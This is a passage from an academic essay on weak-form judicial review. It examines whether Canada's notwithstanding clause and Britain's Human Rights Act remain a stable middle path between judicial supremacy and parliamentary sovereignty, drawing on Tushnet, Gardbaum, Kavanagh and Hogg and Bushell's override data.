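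New Jersey's legislature had no power to override the court, so the case is not an example of weak-form review in the sense that matters most here. It does show that a ruling can be legally final and still change little, because judges depend on other people to permit and build the houses. In the school desegregation cases, by contrast, American judges faced similar local resistance and responded with ever more detailed orders. Tushnet reports both outcomes but does not explain why judges persist in one case and give up in another. Without that explanation, the two histories show that open-ended orders are unpredictable, but they give no reason to expect drift in one direction.

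### Why retreat is a worse sign where an override exists

Judges may also give way to a hostile reaction they foresee, or give way after it comes while insisting that they have been consistent. This happens under strong-form review too. In 1957 the United States Supreme Court decided several cases in favour of alleged Communists, and Congress disapproved. In the conventional account, the Court retreated the next year and went on to uphold prosecutions it would earlier have barred. Tushnet allows that strong-form courts may sometimes need to do this. A legislature that cannot displace a ruling may attack the court instead, so judges give up one position to keep their power over other laws.

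A weak-form system removes that excuse, since the legislature can reject a single ruling and leave the rest of the court's authority alone. If the judges retreat anyway and claim that the new case is different, the public loses both the protection and the record of the disagreement. Tushnet suggests that we might then say the weak-form system is degenerating. He thinks this happened in Canada, where the Supreme Court in 1999 upheld a law that closely followed the dissent in its 1995 decision on sexual-assault complainants' private records.

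To explain why judges would retreat when they don't have to, Tushnet says only that courts are sensitive to politics. Extending the invented example about police searches suggests a further reason. The legislature wanted 70, the court ruled for 50, and the legislature lost 20 points whether it accepted the ruling or overrode it. Those were its only options in the example, but in practice it can also pass its original law again without an override and hope that the judges back down.

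Suppose the legislature loses 5 points in time and effort by trying to get the judges to give way. If it thinks they are as likely to give way as to stand firm, its average loss is 15 points (5 for the attempt plus half of 20), which is less than it would lose by accepting or overriding. If it thinks the chance that they will give way is only one in five, its average loss is 21 points, and the attempt is not worth making.

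So political obstacles to using an override do not always protect the court. A legislature that is afraid to use its override may instead bet that the judges will back down, and the judges must then choose between a second confrontation and a retreat. The example also gives a reason, missing from Tushnet's thesis, for small departures to grow. Each retreat gives the next legislature grounds to expect another, so it is more likely to make the same bet. This assumes that legislatures see a change of position as weakness. They would be wrong if better evidence had persuaded the judges, but a government that wanted to challenge the court might make that mistake anyway.

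### Routine overrides

Weak-form review would become parliamentary sovereignty most directly if the legislature overrode every ruling it lost. Tushnet says that the two would then be indistinguishable, but that this could happen only in a political culture that thought little of the courts' role. In a footnote, he says that a constitution that is easy to amend also amounts to parliamentary sovereignty if politicians feel free to amend it. On this view, a weak-form system and parliamentary sovereignty can have almost the same law and differ in how reluctant politicians are to use their powers.

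The legal scholar Richard Mailey examines that reluctance in *The Notwithstanding Clause and the New Populism*. Section 33, he argues, combines a strong legal power with a political constraint, and the combination works only while enough people see the override as an exceptional way of breaking a tie. Populists, whom he defines as leaders who claim that they alone represent the people, regard a court as an obstacle between the people and their government, so a taboo against overriding judges would not restrain them. If they came to power, Mailey thinks, Canada could slide into parliamentary sovereignty with its constitutional text unchanged. Writing in 2019, he left open whether any Canadian government fitted the description.

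The slide Mailey describes begins with a change in who governs. The taboo against overriding rights might also weaken if one government overrides a right without suffering for it and others notice. By most accounts, though, Quebec's first overrides made other provinces less willing to use the clause. Whether an override strengthens or weakens the taboo seems to depend on how voters react. Provinces have since become more willing to use the clause, and Mach (2026), in *SCC rules Quebec's Bill 21 is valid, legislatures face few limits*, dates a marked increase in overrides from 2018.

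### Overrides made before any ruling

Critics of recent Canadian practice object most to the pre-emptive override. It may prevent judges from giving an opinion, which the public could still read after a responsive override. Because the legislature can renew a pre-emptive override every five years without limit, review might never begin. Global News reported that David Lametti, then the federal justice minister, said the clause "was meant to be the last word" in a dialogue between courts and legislatures and "wasn't meant to be the first word". The Canadian Bar Association has asked the Supreme Court to forbid pre-emptive use. According to the radio station 620 CKRM, it argued that a government that people cannot challenge in court will seem to be above the law.

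The political scientist Emmett Macfarlane (2026), in *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, goes further and treats a pre-emptive override as an implicit admission that the law breaches the Charter. Timing alone cannot prove that, because a government that expects to lose in court may think the judges will get the Charter wrong. This possibility led Tushnet to accept pre-emptive overrides. Leckey (2024), in *Legislative Choices in Using Section 33 and Judicial Scrutiny*, gives the critics some support by finding that recent practice does not fit the idea that legislatures use the clause to disagree with judges about rights. If he is right, Tushnet's conscientious legislature is possible but not typical.

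The line between pre-emptive and responsive overrides is also less sharp than the critics suggest. When Saskatchewan invoked the override in a 1986 law ordering its employees back to work, no court had ruled on that law, but the province's Court of Appeal had already struck down a similar one. The override was formally pre-emptive, but in substance it responded to a judgment whose reasoning was public. The critics' complaint is strongest where no court has considered a comparable law.

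Defenders of pre-emptive overrides begin with the text of section 33 of Canada's Charter, which does not require a legislature to wait for a court ruling. In the November 2026 ruling on Quebec's secularism law, Chief Justice Wagner wrote that an override's validity does not depend on "the existence of a prior judicial decision", as CBA National's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec's secularism law* (2026) reports. *Preventing Constitutional Clauses from Disappearing* also argues that section 33 lets legislatures interpret the scope of rights. If courts could review whether a particular override was justified, they would take that role back.

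Both sides cite Peter Lougheed, the Alberta premier who helped secure the clause. He told Alberta's legislature that he and two other premiers had wanted the legislature to be supreme over the courts. Mailey replies that three premiers did not speak for everyone who framed the Charter, and that Lougheed himself later proposed requiring a 60 per cent majority for an override. Lougheed also wanted to ban pre-emptive use, but *Backdoor Constitutional Amendments to the Notwithstanding Clause* stresses that he wanted to do so by amending the constitution. This suggests he thought pre-emptive overrides were lawful and that allowing them had been a mistake.

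Mailey has a more theoretical objection to reading section 33 as a guarantee of parliamentary sovereignty. Amending Canada's constitution requires special majorities, so on this view its framers cannot have regarded ordinary majorities as sovereign over it. Reading section 33 that way would imply that they bound legislatures and released them at the same time. This argument seems too quick, because section 33 covers only some rights, for five years at a time, and does not change the Charter's text. A constitution can consistently let legislatures override religious freedom for a limited time while giving them no such power over voting rights.

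The democratic defence is that voters can hold a government to account for an override when courts cannot. As Mailey acknowledges, an election falls between an override and its renewal, so a government must defend its choice or lose the power to repeat it. Quebec's lawyer, Isabelle Brunet, told the Supreme Court that "elected representatives and the electorate are also guardians of the Constitution" (Libman, 2026, *Minority rights hang in the balance after Supreme Court hearings*). The losing side seems to have drawn a similar lesson. Joe Ortona, chair of the English Montreal School Board, called the judgment "the end of the legal road" and promised to keep the issue on the ballot at every provincial election, with the 2029 renewal in view (CityNews, 2026, *Supreme Court of Canada upholds most of Quebec's secularism law*).

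An election is a crude test of an override, though. Voters choose a government on many issues at once, so re-electing it doesn't prove that they approve of the override, just as a legislature's silence doesn't prove that it agrees with a ruling. The people whose rights are at stake may also be a small minority who can't win an election on the issue. But this second objection applies just as much to responsive overrides. Anyone who finds it decisive should oppose weak-form review altogether, since such review always lets a majority have the last word.

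Only pre-emptive use of the clause deprives voters of information. Leckey notes that how a legislature uses the clause may significantly affect what voters know about a law's effect on rights. Without a court judgment, they have to rely on what the government and its opponents say.

Courts could fill that gap by declaring that a law breaches rights even while an override keeps it in force. Saskatchewan argued that its pre-emptive override had removed the courts' jurisdiction to do this, but a majority of the province's Court of Appeal disagreed. According to the law firm Blakes, the majority held that section 33 does not alter the content of a right and only allows a law to operate despite it. On that theory, a declaration does not contradict the legislature. *Preventing Constitutional Clauses from Disappearing* instead treats an override as the legislature's own reading of the right, so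 a declaration would add a second reading by the court.

The pre-emptive override does much less damage to weak-form review in a country whose courts can still issue declarations, so the critics' claim that it removes review depends heavily on whether courts keep that power. A legislature may also face a legal limit on renewing an override endlessly. Torys reports that three of the seven judges in 2026 thought a legislature could not use section 33 to impair or extinguish a right permanently, but they were not a majority, so their view did not become law.

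### Both drifts in one country

A country could drift toward strong-form review on some subjects and parliamentary sovereignty on others. Tushnet observed that the South African court that issued the mild order in *Grootboom* had exercised strong-form review in more traditional civil liberties cases. In his 2008 book, he wrote that for weak-form review to survive, people must give the courts' statements some weight, but only as much as the courts' institutional advantages justify. The public probably won't strike that balance equally well on every subject. People may trust judges a great deal on how to run a fair trial, which would make those rulings final, and very little on language or religion, which would make those rulings easy to ignore.

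Such a country could still appear to have weak-form review overall. The same book places systems on a scale by how long judicial interpretations can be expected to last. If a country had equal numbers of rulings on police powers and religious dress, and the first kind lasted forty years while the second kind were gone within months, the average would be about twenty years. That would put the country in the middle of the scale, even though none of its rulings lasted close to twenty years.

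The average would also hide who loses. In this country, both of the worries that weak-form review promised to ease return in full. A teacher who wants to wear a headscarf has no effective protection from the courts, and the judges' power over police searches does not help that teacher. A majority that wants different rules on police searches has no practical means of getting them.

A country would better deserve the label "weak-form" if subjects could move between the group on which courts prevail and the group on which the legislature prevails. Quebec's rule on commercial signs moved in this way. The legislature prevailed for the five years of its override, and the Supreme Court's view largely prevailed after that. A country where this happened regularly would have weak-form review even if every subject seemed to belong to one group or the other in any given year. If subjects never moved,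 the country would have judicial supremacy on some and parliamentary sovereignty on the rest.

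## The case that weak-form review is a stable middle path

Two defenders of weak-form review have nearly opposite ideas of a healthy system. Stephen Gardbaum, who named the new Commonwealth model, thinks it can last if legislatures sometimes override the courts, and he regards their reluctance as a problem. Kavanagh argues that the drafters of the Canadian and British systems wanted overrides to be very rare, so the reluctance suggests that the systems are working. If she is right, Tushnet was wrong to treat the scarcity of overrides as a sign of escalation.

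### The parts of Gardbaum's model

In a 2001 article, Gardbaum argued that several Commonwealth bills of rights had separated the power to review laws from the power to have the last word on them, though the two usually go together. He developed the idea into a full theory in a 2013 book. Gardbaum's *Le nouveau modèle de constitutionnalisme du Commonwealth*, which is in English despite its title, condenses the theoretical half of that book.

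In his account, the new model requires four things. The country must have a written bill of rights with legal force, either in the constitution or in a statute. Ministers and legislators must examine bills for their effect on rights before passing them. Courts must have a power to protect rights that goes beyond the ordinary interpretation of statutes. And the legislature must be able to have the last word by an ordinary majority vote.

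The term "weak-form review" covers only what happens in court and afterwards, but Gardbaum thinks the scrutiny of bills before they pass matters too. Some laws never reach a court, and most that do have already harmed someone. Legislators can also ask directly whether a policy is fair, whereas judges have to work from a legal text, earlier decisions and the facts of one case. But legislators who want to be re-elected may neglect criminal defendants, asylum seekers and others with little electoral influence, and independent judges are under less pressure to do so. Gardbaum therefore places the courts between two rounds of political debate, one before a law passes and one after a court rules against it.

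Gardbaum compares a court's role under weak-form review to that of the British House of Lords, which can delay a bill, rather than the United States Senate, which can veto one. A court with a power like the Lords' can make a legislature reconsider in public but can't stop it. If that is enough to correct legislators' blind spots, he argues, a judicial veto departs from majority rule more than necessary.

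Gardbaum illustrates the difference with abortion law as it stood when he wrote. Germany's constitutional court had largely settled the question and left legislators little more than a choice of means. The United States Supreme Court prohibited some restrictions and let legislatures choose among the rest. At the federal level in Australia, elected politicians decided the whole question. In Britain, a court could declare the abortion statute incompatible with Convention rights, but Parliament could still keep it. British judges could therefore influence the answer without settling any part of it, which is what Gardbaum means by a middle position.

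### What a seldom-used power changes

In the two older models, the institution with the last word uses it almost automatically, a legislature by passing a law and a court by deciding a case. In the new model, the legislature has the last word but no duty to use it. Gardbaum treats this gap between having the power and using it as a defining feature, so a legislature that debates a ruling and accepts it is using the system as he intends.

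He also argues that even if Canadian legislatures hardly ever use the override, Canadian rulings are more democratically legitimate than American ones because a majority could displace them. The argument has some force, since a Canadian voter who dislikes a Charter ruling can blame the legislators who left it alone, while an American legislator can truthfully say that an ordinary statute would not help. But the blame is fair only if legislators could really have acted, and Tushnet argues that veto points and crowded agendas often prevent them. Gardbaum accepts a version of this limit. He sees no problem with legislatures complying while refusal remains "a realistic political possibility", but he does see one in a culture where they comply as a matter of course.

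In this theory, having the last word means deciding whether the particular law a court has reviewed stays in force. Some scholars think that American legislatures have the last word in practice too, because they can pass a new law after losing. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let Congress veto executive decisions, and Congress went on putting the same kind of veto into hundreds of laws. Gardbaum replies that the Court still decided whether the provision before it remained law, and could do the same with every later one. By this measure, a legislature that rewrites a statute to satisfy a court has not had the last word.

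### How courts and legislatures should behave

Gardbaum attributes the model's failures more to how courts and legislatures behave than to how a constitution allocates powers. Most of the failures he lists are ones Tushnet called degeneration and escalation, but Gardbaum adds that judges can themselves bring about judicial supremacy by acting as though their rulings were final. He proposes norms for both institutions as a remedy.

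Gardbaum argues that judges should say what they think the right requires, rather than asking only whether the legislature's view was reasonable. This makes weak-form review stricter than review by a deferential strong-form court, and he prefers it because it gives the legislature more overrides it can defend. Suppose people challenge 100 laws, and the judges disagree with the legislature about 30 of them but think only 5 are unreasonable. A court that strikes down only unreasonable laws will rule against 5. To justify an override, the legislature must then usually argue that the judges were wrong to call its view unreasonable, which is hard to explain to voters and seldom true. A court that gives its own opinion will rule against 30 laws, and in 25 of those cases the legislature has a reasonable view to defend. Gardbaum wants legislatures to use the override in cases like these. He allows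 that judges might need to be more lenient if they ruled against more laws than a legislature had the political strength to contest.

The legislature should first reconsider the issue seriously, with enough time and an honest debate about principle. It may then override the court if its own view is reasonable, for example because it finds a dissenting judge more persuasive or thinks the legal reasoning too narrow for a moral question. Popularity alone does not justify an override. Gardbaum does not want judges to enforce these conditions, because that would return the last word to the courts.

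Gardbaum argues that even unenforceable norms can restrain politicians, since scholars generally think an informal norm already stops Canadian legislatures from using section 33. The example shows that norms can bind, but it also counts against his position. The Canadian norm is not to override at all, which is simpler to follow than a norm that permits reasonable overrides after proper debate.

He also disputes how much a failure in one country would prove. In Japan and several Scandinavian countries, courts may strike down laws but almost never do, so their systems work much like parliamentary sovereignty. Nobody concludes from this that strong-form review is generally unstable. A critic of weak-form review should therefore have to show that its combination of features tends to collapse, not just that it collapsed once. That standard is fair, but each failure of weak-form review counts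 for more because there are only a handful of cases, while strong-form review has many surviving examples to set against its failures.

### Three yardsticks and four countries

Gardbaum uses his ideal to judge real systems on operational stability, distinctness from the two older models, and success. A country can do well on one measure and badly on another. If its legislature has complied with every ruling for forty years and shows no sign of changing, the system is stable but hardly distinct from strong-form review. Tushnet's claim that systems cluster near the poles concerns distinctness, and his claim that they drift out of the middle concerns stability.

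The four countries Gardbaum studied met his standards to different degrees. King (2015), reviewing his book in *Rights and the Rule of Law in Third Way Constitutionalism*, reports that Gardbaum admired the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which examines bills before they pass. Gardbaum thought Canada was weakest at this stage because its scrutiny takes place inside the government. In King's summary, none of the four met Gardbaum's standard for what legislatures should do after a ruling. The British and Canadian parliaments tended to comply with rulings, while New Zealand and Australia had few cases and uninterested legislatures.

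Gardbaum seems to have accepted that practice fell short of the theory. According to Francis (2013) in *Book Notes*, Gardbaum uses his final chapter to answer the charge of instability, acknowledge how hard it is to apply the theory, and propose reforms. Kavanagh lists him among the scholars who would reword section 33 so that an override expressed disagreement with a court rather than hostility to rights.

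Gardbaum's account of the ideal suggests other changes. A minister would give the legislature a detailed, reasoned report on each bill's effect on rights. A non-partisan committee would hear independent witnesses and publish its concerns in plain language before the main debate. He also considers a clause like section 33 that would make his conditions for a legitimate override legal duties, though courts could not enforce them. He notes that such a clause would not work in Britain, because a declaration of incompatibility has no legal effect to override.

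### What King objects to

King complains that Gardbaum moves between describing these systems and prescribing how they should operate. The difference affects what the theory can show about stability. The model fails to describe the four countries at its most distinctive stage, because their legislatures do not reconsider rulings in the way it requires. It may be attractive as a prescription, but nobody has seen it operate long enough to know whether it would last.

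King also thinks Gardbaum's case for judicial review undermines his case for the override. Gardbaum wants courts involved partly because legislatures neglect unpopular people, yet he lets those same legislatures reject the courts' conclusions. Gardbaum answers that a judgment changes the politics by informing voters and making an unjust law harder to defend. That may work, but overrides then have to be politically hard enough to deter bad ones and easy enough to permit good ones. Gardbaum wants better norms partly to make legitimate overrides easier. Whether this can be done without also making illegitimate ones easier depends on voters being able to tell them apart.

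Another worry is that judges might follow Gardbaum's advice when legislators don't. In the example of 100 challenged laws, frank judges rule against 30. If the legislature then complies every time, the country loses 25 laws that the judges would have called reasonable and that a more deferential court would have left in place. King argues more generally that unapologetic courts and compliant legislatures could together make matters worse. He adds that Gardbaum does not discuss whether judges should sometimes hold back because they know less than the government about the subject.

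King's main objection is that legislatures would treat judgments as legal advice. A person could spend years proving that a law violates his rights, win, and then find that the legislature merely disagreed. King thinks this would seriously damage the rule of law and that Gardbaum is too optimistic about how legislatures would cooperate. The objection applies to any override that displaces a ruling, but it is stronger when overrides are common. Litigants can still rely on a favorable ruling if the legislature overrides one in fifty, but not if it overrides every second one. Kavanagh starts from the same concern.

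### Kavanagh on what the drafters wanted

Many scholars are disappointed that overrides are rare and look for what went wrong. Kavanagh replies that the drafters in both countries expected overrides to be rare and deliberately made them difficult.

In Canada, Pierre Trudeau, the prime minister during the Charter negotiations, opposed the notwithstanding clause and accepted it only with a time limit. He and other opponents hoped that legislatures would leave it unused, as they had left a similar clause in the 1960 Canadian Bill of Rights. Its supporters did not propose frequent use either. Allan Blakeney, the premier of Saskatchewan, called it a "constitutional escape valve", and Peter Lougheed wrote of rights that were "subject to a final political judgment in certain instances". Politicians who negotiated the clause described it as a remedy for court rulings that were absurd or clearly against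 the public interest. They required an express declaration and set a five-year limit to discourage casual use.

The British government considered the Canadian combination of judicial invalidation and legislative override, but rejected it because letting judges invalidate statutes seemed to contradict parliamentary sovereignty. The White Paper that preceded the Human Rights Act said that a declaration of incompatibility would "almost certainly prompt the Government and Parliament to change the law". Jack Straw, the Home Secretary, who took the bill through the House of Commons, predicted that in the overwhelming majority of cases ministers would conclude that "we shall have to accept it". The government foresaw exceptions in highly controversial cases. Gardbaum notes that Straw gave the example of a court declaring Britain's abortion law incompatible with a right to life of the foetus.

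This history is good evidence against the view that the drafters planned a frequent exchange of rulings and overrides, but it is weaker evidence on two other points. The Canadian drafters disagreed about the notwithstanding clause, and some people defended it as a way to preserve parliamentary sovereignty, so the hope that nobody would use it belonged mainly to its opponents. In Britain, the fast-track procedure makes it easy to comply with a ruling, but Parliament can also keep the law by doing nothing.

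More importantly, the history does not show why later legislatures complied. If the Canadian drafters deliberately made overriding politically difficult, that difficulty still explains the compliance. The drafters' intention does not answer Tushnet either, because a system that makes rulings final has judicial supremacy in practice whether or not its drafters intended that.

### Comity as a reason to comply

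Kavanagh therefore needs a further argument, which she bases on comity. She accepts that the risk of political damage discourages overrides but does not think it is the main reason legislatures hold back. Legislators who think a ruling is mistaken still have reason to respect the court that made it. She calls this a second-order reason, meaning one that does not depend on whether the ruling is right. Judges act on a similar reason when they apply a statute they think is unwise.

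She argues that regular overrides would do three kinds of damage. Judges who expected politicians to discard unwelcome rulings would find it harder to hold a government to account. Rulings would lose their authority, which lies in binding people who disagree with them. And litigants would go through a long case without getting a final answer about their rights. She concludes that a legislature should presume that it will comply with a ruling, and should override it only for strong reasons in exceptional circumstances. She thinks mere disagreement is not enough, and so differs sharply from Gardbaum, who would allow an override based on reasonable disagreement after serious debate.

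She draws an analogy with precedent. A court ordinarily follows its earlier decisions even when it would now decide them differently, and overrules one only when the reasons for doing so are strong. Few people would say that a court loses the power to overrule by seldom using it.

The best evidence for comity is behaviour that fear of a political backlash can't explain, such as British compliance with rulings in favour of unpopular groups. Kavanagh also reports that British parliamentarians do not generally distinguish between a declaration of incompatibility, which has no binding force, and other rulings of the higher courts. This supports her claim that they feel an obligation to comply. But a Parliament that treats declarations as binding behaves much like a legislature under judicial supremacy, which makes it harder to call weak-form review a middle path.

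Kavanagh also opposes the proposal by Gardbaum and others to reword section 33, because a clause written for honest disagreement would assume good faith that politicians may not have. She cites David Cameron, who as prime minister told Parliament that giving prisoners the vote would make him "physically ill". Politicians with a respectable disagreement can already explain it when they use the clause. But the reformers object to how voters understand the clause's wording, and ministers' freedom to explain their reasons only partly answers that objection.

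### The ban on political advertising

Kavanagh uses Britain's ban on paid political advertising in the Communications Act 2003 to show that the presumption can give way. An earlier decision of the European Court of Human Rights had suggested that such a ban might violate freedom of expression. The British government looked for a narrower rule that would fit the decision, but concluded that only a complete ban would protect politics from the influence of wealthy advertisers. The minister therefore told Parliament that she could not state that the bill was compatible with Convention rights, a step she described as exceptional, and Parliament passed the bill.

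The British and European courts both later upheld this law on campaigning. The British judges thought it reasonable to expect elected politicians to be especially sensitive to what protects democracy. Kavanagh sees the episode as collaboration, since Parliament took the earlier ruling seriously and the courts gave weight to Parliament's careful reasons.

It shows that ministers in a generally compliant country could still depart from a court's reasoning, and that the law could survive in court even when they did so openly. But no British court ruled against the ban before or after Parliament passed it, so Parliament never had to decide whether to keep a law that British judges had condemned. The subject was also unusually favourable to Parliament, because legislators can claim special knowledge of elections. Stronger evidence would be a case in which Parliament rejected a declaration of incompatibility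 for good reasons and its relations with the courts then recovered.

### How this differs from judicial supremacy

If legislatures almost always comply, weak-form review may look like judicial supremacy with an unused clause attached. In a 2006 article, Waldron classified Canada as a strong-form system because its legislatures used the override so little. Kavanagh similarly argued in an earlier book, *Constitutional Review under the UK Human Rights Act* (2009), that the Act gives judges strong powers, similar to those of courts under an entrenched bill of rights. In the title of a 2015 article, she asked what was so weak about weak-form review in the United Kingdom. She cites that article in her later one on the pressure that Strasbourg adds to a declaration.

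Even if Kavanagh is right that overrides should be rare, the system may no longer be weak in practice. The best reply is that a presumption against using the override differs from a prohibition, even when both usually produce the same result. After a disastrous ruling, a legislature with an override can act within weeks, which no legislature under strong-form review can do. Kavanagh compares the override to a boiler's safety valve, which may work perfectly even if it has not opened for twenty years. An override can also influence results without being used, as the example of police searches showed.

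The reply depends on legislatures being able to use their power to override. The legal theorist Adrian Vermeule suggests that a constitutional power can atrophy, so that people come to see its use as prohibited instead of optional. Kavanagh objects that overriding was never common enough for the practice to decay, and that the power's real status is between optional and prohibited. That position is coherent, but long compliance alone can't confirm it, because anyone who believes in a presumption against overriding can say, after each ruling a legislature accepts, that the circumstances were not exceptional enough.

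The claim needs a test that it could fail. One test would be to name in advance the kind of ruling that would justify an override, as the Home Secretary did with abortion, and see what happens if a court makes such a ruling. Another would be to examine whether ministers who comply with a ruling they dislike seriously consider using the override and give reasons against it. If they never consider it, the power has become a formality and Waldron's classification is better.

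### What stability requires

Neither defence adequately explains what would restore a system after a shock. A weak-form system is stable only if an unusual run of overrides, or an unusually long period without any, tends to correct itself. A hypothetical example can show how much this correction depends on public reaction.

Suppose a court makes a series of rulings that the legislature dislikes. The legislature loses between 0 and 40 points by accepting a ruling, with every amount equally likely, and it overrides whenever accepting would lose it more than overriding. It will override about half the rulings if each override loses it 20 points, and about a quarter if each loses it 30.

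Now suppose that each response makes the next override 2 points harder or easier politically. In a country where habit dominates, an override makes the next one easier because people get used to it, and compliance makes the next one harder because politicians begin to think of the power as forbidden. In a country where overrides provoke a backlash, an override makes the next one harder because it angers voters, and compliance makes the next one easier because it lets the anger fade.

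| Override cost | Share of rulings the legislature overrides | Average change in cost, habit | Average change in cost, backlash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | Falls by 2 (cannot go below 0) | Rises by 2 |
| 10 | Three quarters | Falls by 1 | Rises by 1 |
| 20 | Half | None | None |
| 30 | A quarter | Rises by 1 | Falls by 1 |
| 40 | None | Rises by 2 | Falls by 2 |

In both countries, a cost of 20 stays the same on average, but only the country with a backlash returns to 20 after a disturbance. Under habit, a cost of 30 rises to 31 on average after the next ruling, and its distance from 20 grows by a tenth with each ruling. After about eight rulings the cost passes 40 and the legislature stops overriding. A cost that starts at 10 falls to zero just as fast, and the legislature then overrides every ruling.

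Habit would therefore fill the gap in Tushnet's argument and explain why he could find reasons for drift in opposite directions. The same mechanism would produce both escalation and degeneration. Early events would decide which one a country gets, so it would matter a good deal whether the first few rulings happened to be ones its legislature could accept.

The backlash example supports the idea of a stable middle path, though the legislature need not override half of the court's rulings for the system to be stable. Suppose each override makes the next one harder by 19 points, and each act of compliance makes it easier by 1. The difficulty then settles at a level where the legislature overrides about one ruling in twenty, because one rise of 19 cancels nineteen falls of 1. Kavanagh can therefore be right that a system with very few overrides is stable, but only if overriding becomes easier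 again during the years without overrides. If it keeps getting harder, the system is moving toward judicial supremacy during those years.

A count of overrides can't distinguish backlash from habit, since both can produce a long period without any. A better test is whether an override makes the next one harder and whether long disuse makes it easier. Canada offers evidence of both mechanisms. Anger at Quebec's early overrides made the clause harder to use elsewhere, a sign of backlash. But disuse did not quickly restore it, and after three decades many observers assumed the clause was dead, which fits habit. Kavanagh's more recent impression that overriding has become much easier could mean that the anger finally faded, or that a few governments have begun to make overriding normal.

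Judges can also push a system back towards the middle. As overriding becomes harder, a confident court may go further in its rulings, which gives the legislature more to gain by overriding. But judges have no reason to go beyond what they think the constitution requires. Once overriding is so hard that the legislature wouldn't do it even over its widest real disagreement with the court, bolder rulings can't bring the override back into use. When overriding becomes easy, judges can make overrides rarer by ruling more cautiously, but then the legislature gets its way because the judges have given ground.

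Comity may correct small disturbances but fail under large ones. Kavanagh describes it as part of a long relationship in which each side's restraint depends on the other's. That relationship can survive one carefully explained override, but repeated confrontations may provoke retaliation, after which neither side has much reason to hold back. She recognises that these norms become fragile when leaders treat contempt for them as a virtue. She wants opponents and voters to condemn abusive overrides and make them an election issue, which in effect means keeping the backlash strong.

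Gardbaum would instead make justified overrides more respectable. His reform would help if voters learned to accept reasonable overrides and kept punishing unreasonable ones. If they merely got used to overrides, the reform would start to move the system towards parliamentary sovereignty. Kavanagh's approach carries the opposite risk, because if voters condemned every override, court rulings would become final.

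### Tushnet's later view

Tushnet came to put more weight on the conditions under which weak-form review works. In *Weak-Form Judicial Review* (2004), he already argued that the system's success depends on whether legislators are committed to constitutional values. This is close to Gardbaum's position that the system's survival depends on conduct.

By 2013 Tushnet thought that weak-form review might have come to predominate in practice in at least some fields, most notably social and economic rights. In 2003 he had used the difficulty of passing a law to help explain why rulings stood. In 2013, following the constitutional scholar Rosalind Dixon, he wrote that legislative inertia and the work of building coalitions may also lead a legislature to overlook a constitutional problem. A court can bring the problem to the legislature's attention, and the legislature can then fix it or deliberately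 decline to. He also speculated that weak-form review might be useful for older civil liberties such as seditious speech.

This view is more hopeful than the one he took in 2003, but it does not show that override systems stay in the middle. In social and economic rights cases, review is often weak because courts issue open-ended orders, like the one in *Grootboom*. Such orders could be common and lasting even if override systems drifted towards judicial or legislative supremacy.

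In 2019 Tushnet introduced a symposium on weak-form review, and Gardbaum wrote the reply. Tushnet had first approached the subject through Peter Hogg and Allison Bushell Thornton's theory that the Charter created opportunities for dialogue between legislatures and courts. Judging by the titles in ICONnect's *Volume 17 Issue 3*, the contributors were comparing varieties of weak-form review and considering whether other countries could adopt the Commonwealth approach. Some suspicion of instability remained, since one article was about whether Hong Kong's statutory rights had produced constitutional supremacy in fact. Tushnet had moved from doubting that weak-form review could last to treating it as an established type whose success varies by subject and country. That is a softer claim than the instability thesis, though it is compatible with his original caution that the drift was not inevitable.

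## Why Canada's Parliament has never used the override

Canada's federal Parliament has had the power to override Charter rights since 1982 but has never used it. In that time, the courts have struck down federal laws on drugs, tobacco, abortion, tax investigations and Sunday trading. The federal level in Canada is an obvious place to look for evidence that weak-form review can turn into judicial supremacy without any change in the written law.

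Much depends on why Parliament held back. Its members may have agreed with the courts, in which case we would expect ministers to have accepted the substance of each ruling and not tried to restore the old policy by other means. Or they may have disagreed but feared the consequences of an override. We would then expect replacement laws that gave up as little as the judges would allow, and an override once a government faced a ruling that most voters disliked. Or federal politicians may have followed a norm, which we would expect to hold even when an override would be popular. If the norm is comity, ministers would consider the override in exceptional cases and explain their decision, but if it is a taboo, they would not consider it at all.

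Kavanagh reports that commentators often give another explanation, which is that governments have less drastic options. They can pass a narrower law, or defend a new one in court as a reasonable limit on the right. If these options usually recover most of the policy, even a small political penalty will deter them from using the override. This is still deterrence, but it is mild because the legislature gives up little by accepting the ruling.

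Section 33 also suits provinces better than it suits the federal government. Provincial leaders wanted a way to reverse rulings that might affect "the basic social institutions of a province or region". A Quebec premier can therefore present an override as a defence of the province's character, while a federal minister has no comparable argument.

### Hogg and Bushell's count

The best-known evidence on how Parliament has responded to rulings comes from Hogg and Bushell (1997), in *The Charter Dialogue between Courts and Legislatures*. They collected 65 cases in which a court had struck down a law under the Charter, including every such decision of the Supreme Court, lower-court decisions discussed in Hogg's constitutional law textbook, and a few recent additions. For each case, they searched the statutes and regulations for a response.

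Hogg and Bushell found a legislative response in 52 of the 65 Charter cases they studied, or 80 per cent, and 39 of those responses came within two years. Most of the new laws pursued the same aim as the old ones with more protection for the right at issue. Hogg and Bushell concluded that a Charter ruling rarely blocks what a legislature wants to do, and that courts and legislatures have a "dialogue" in which the legislature can usually have the last word.

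Their results for federal laws are as follows.

| What the legislature did | Federal Parliament | All legislatures |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the law before the final ruling | 9 | 11 |
| Changed the law after the ruling | 21 | 33 |
| Repealed the law | 3 | 7 |
| Used the override | 0 | 2 |
| Did nothing | 10 | 13 |
| Total | 43 | 66 |

The second total is 66 because Quebec responded to *Ford* twice, first with an override and later with a revised law. Parliament did not simply give in in all ten of the federal cases without a response. Two were rulings on election law from the previous two years, and in a third the government tried and failed to pass a new law.

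Parliament overrode none of the 43 adverse rulings up to 1997, but this does not prove that the federal power was already useless. If Parliament would override one adverse ruling in twenty, and each decision were independent of the others, the chance of no override in 43 rulings would be 0.95⁴³, or about 11 per cent. If it would override one in fifty, the chance would be about 42 per cent. The record therefore makes it very unlikely that Parliament was willing to use the power often, but it is consistent with Parliament saving the power for rare cases.

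A longer record of 86 rulings is more informative. Over that many rulings, a Parliament that would override one in twenty has only about a 1 per cent chance of never doing so, but one that would override one in fifty still has about an 18 per cent chance. Parliament also had fewer than 86 opportunities to use the override, because some of the rulings concerned voting rights, which section 33 does not cover.

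### Does obedience count as dialogue?

Manfredi and Kelly (1999), in *Six Degrees of Dialogue*, criticised how Hogg and Bushell selected and classified cases. Courts struck down a law in only 46 per cent of successful Charter claims between 1984 and 1997, and the share fell from 63 per cent up to 1992 to 25 per cent afterwards. Hogg and Bushell's study therefore missed many cases in which a court rewrote a statute or ruled against officials. It also relied on one author's textbook to identify the important lower-court decisions, and counted a single new drug law as a response to several different rulings.

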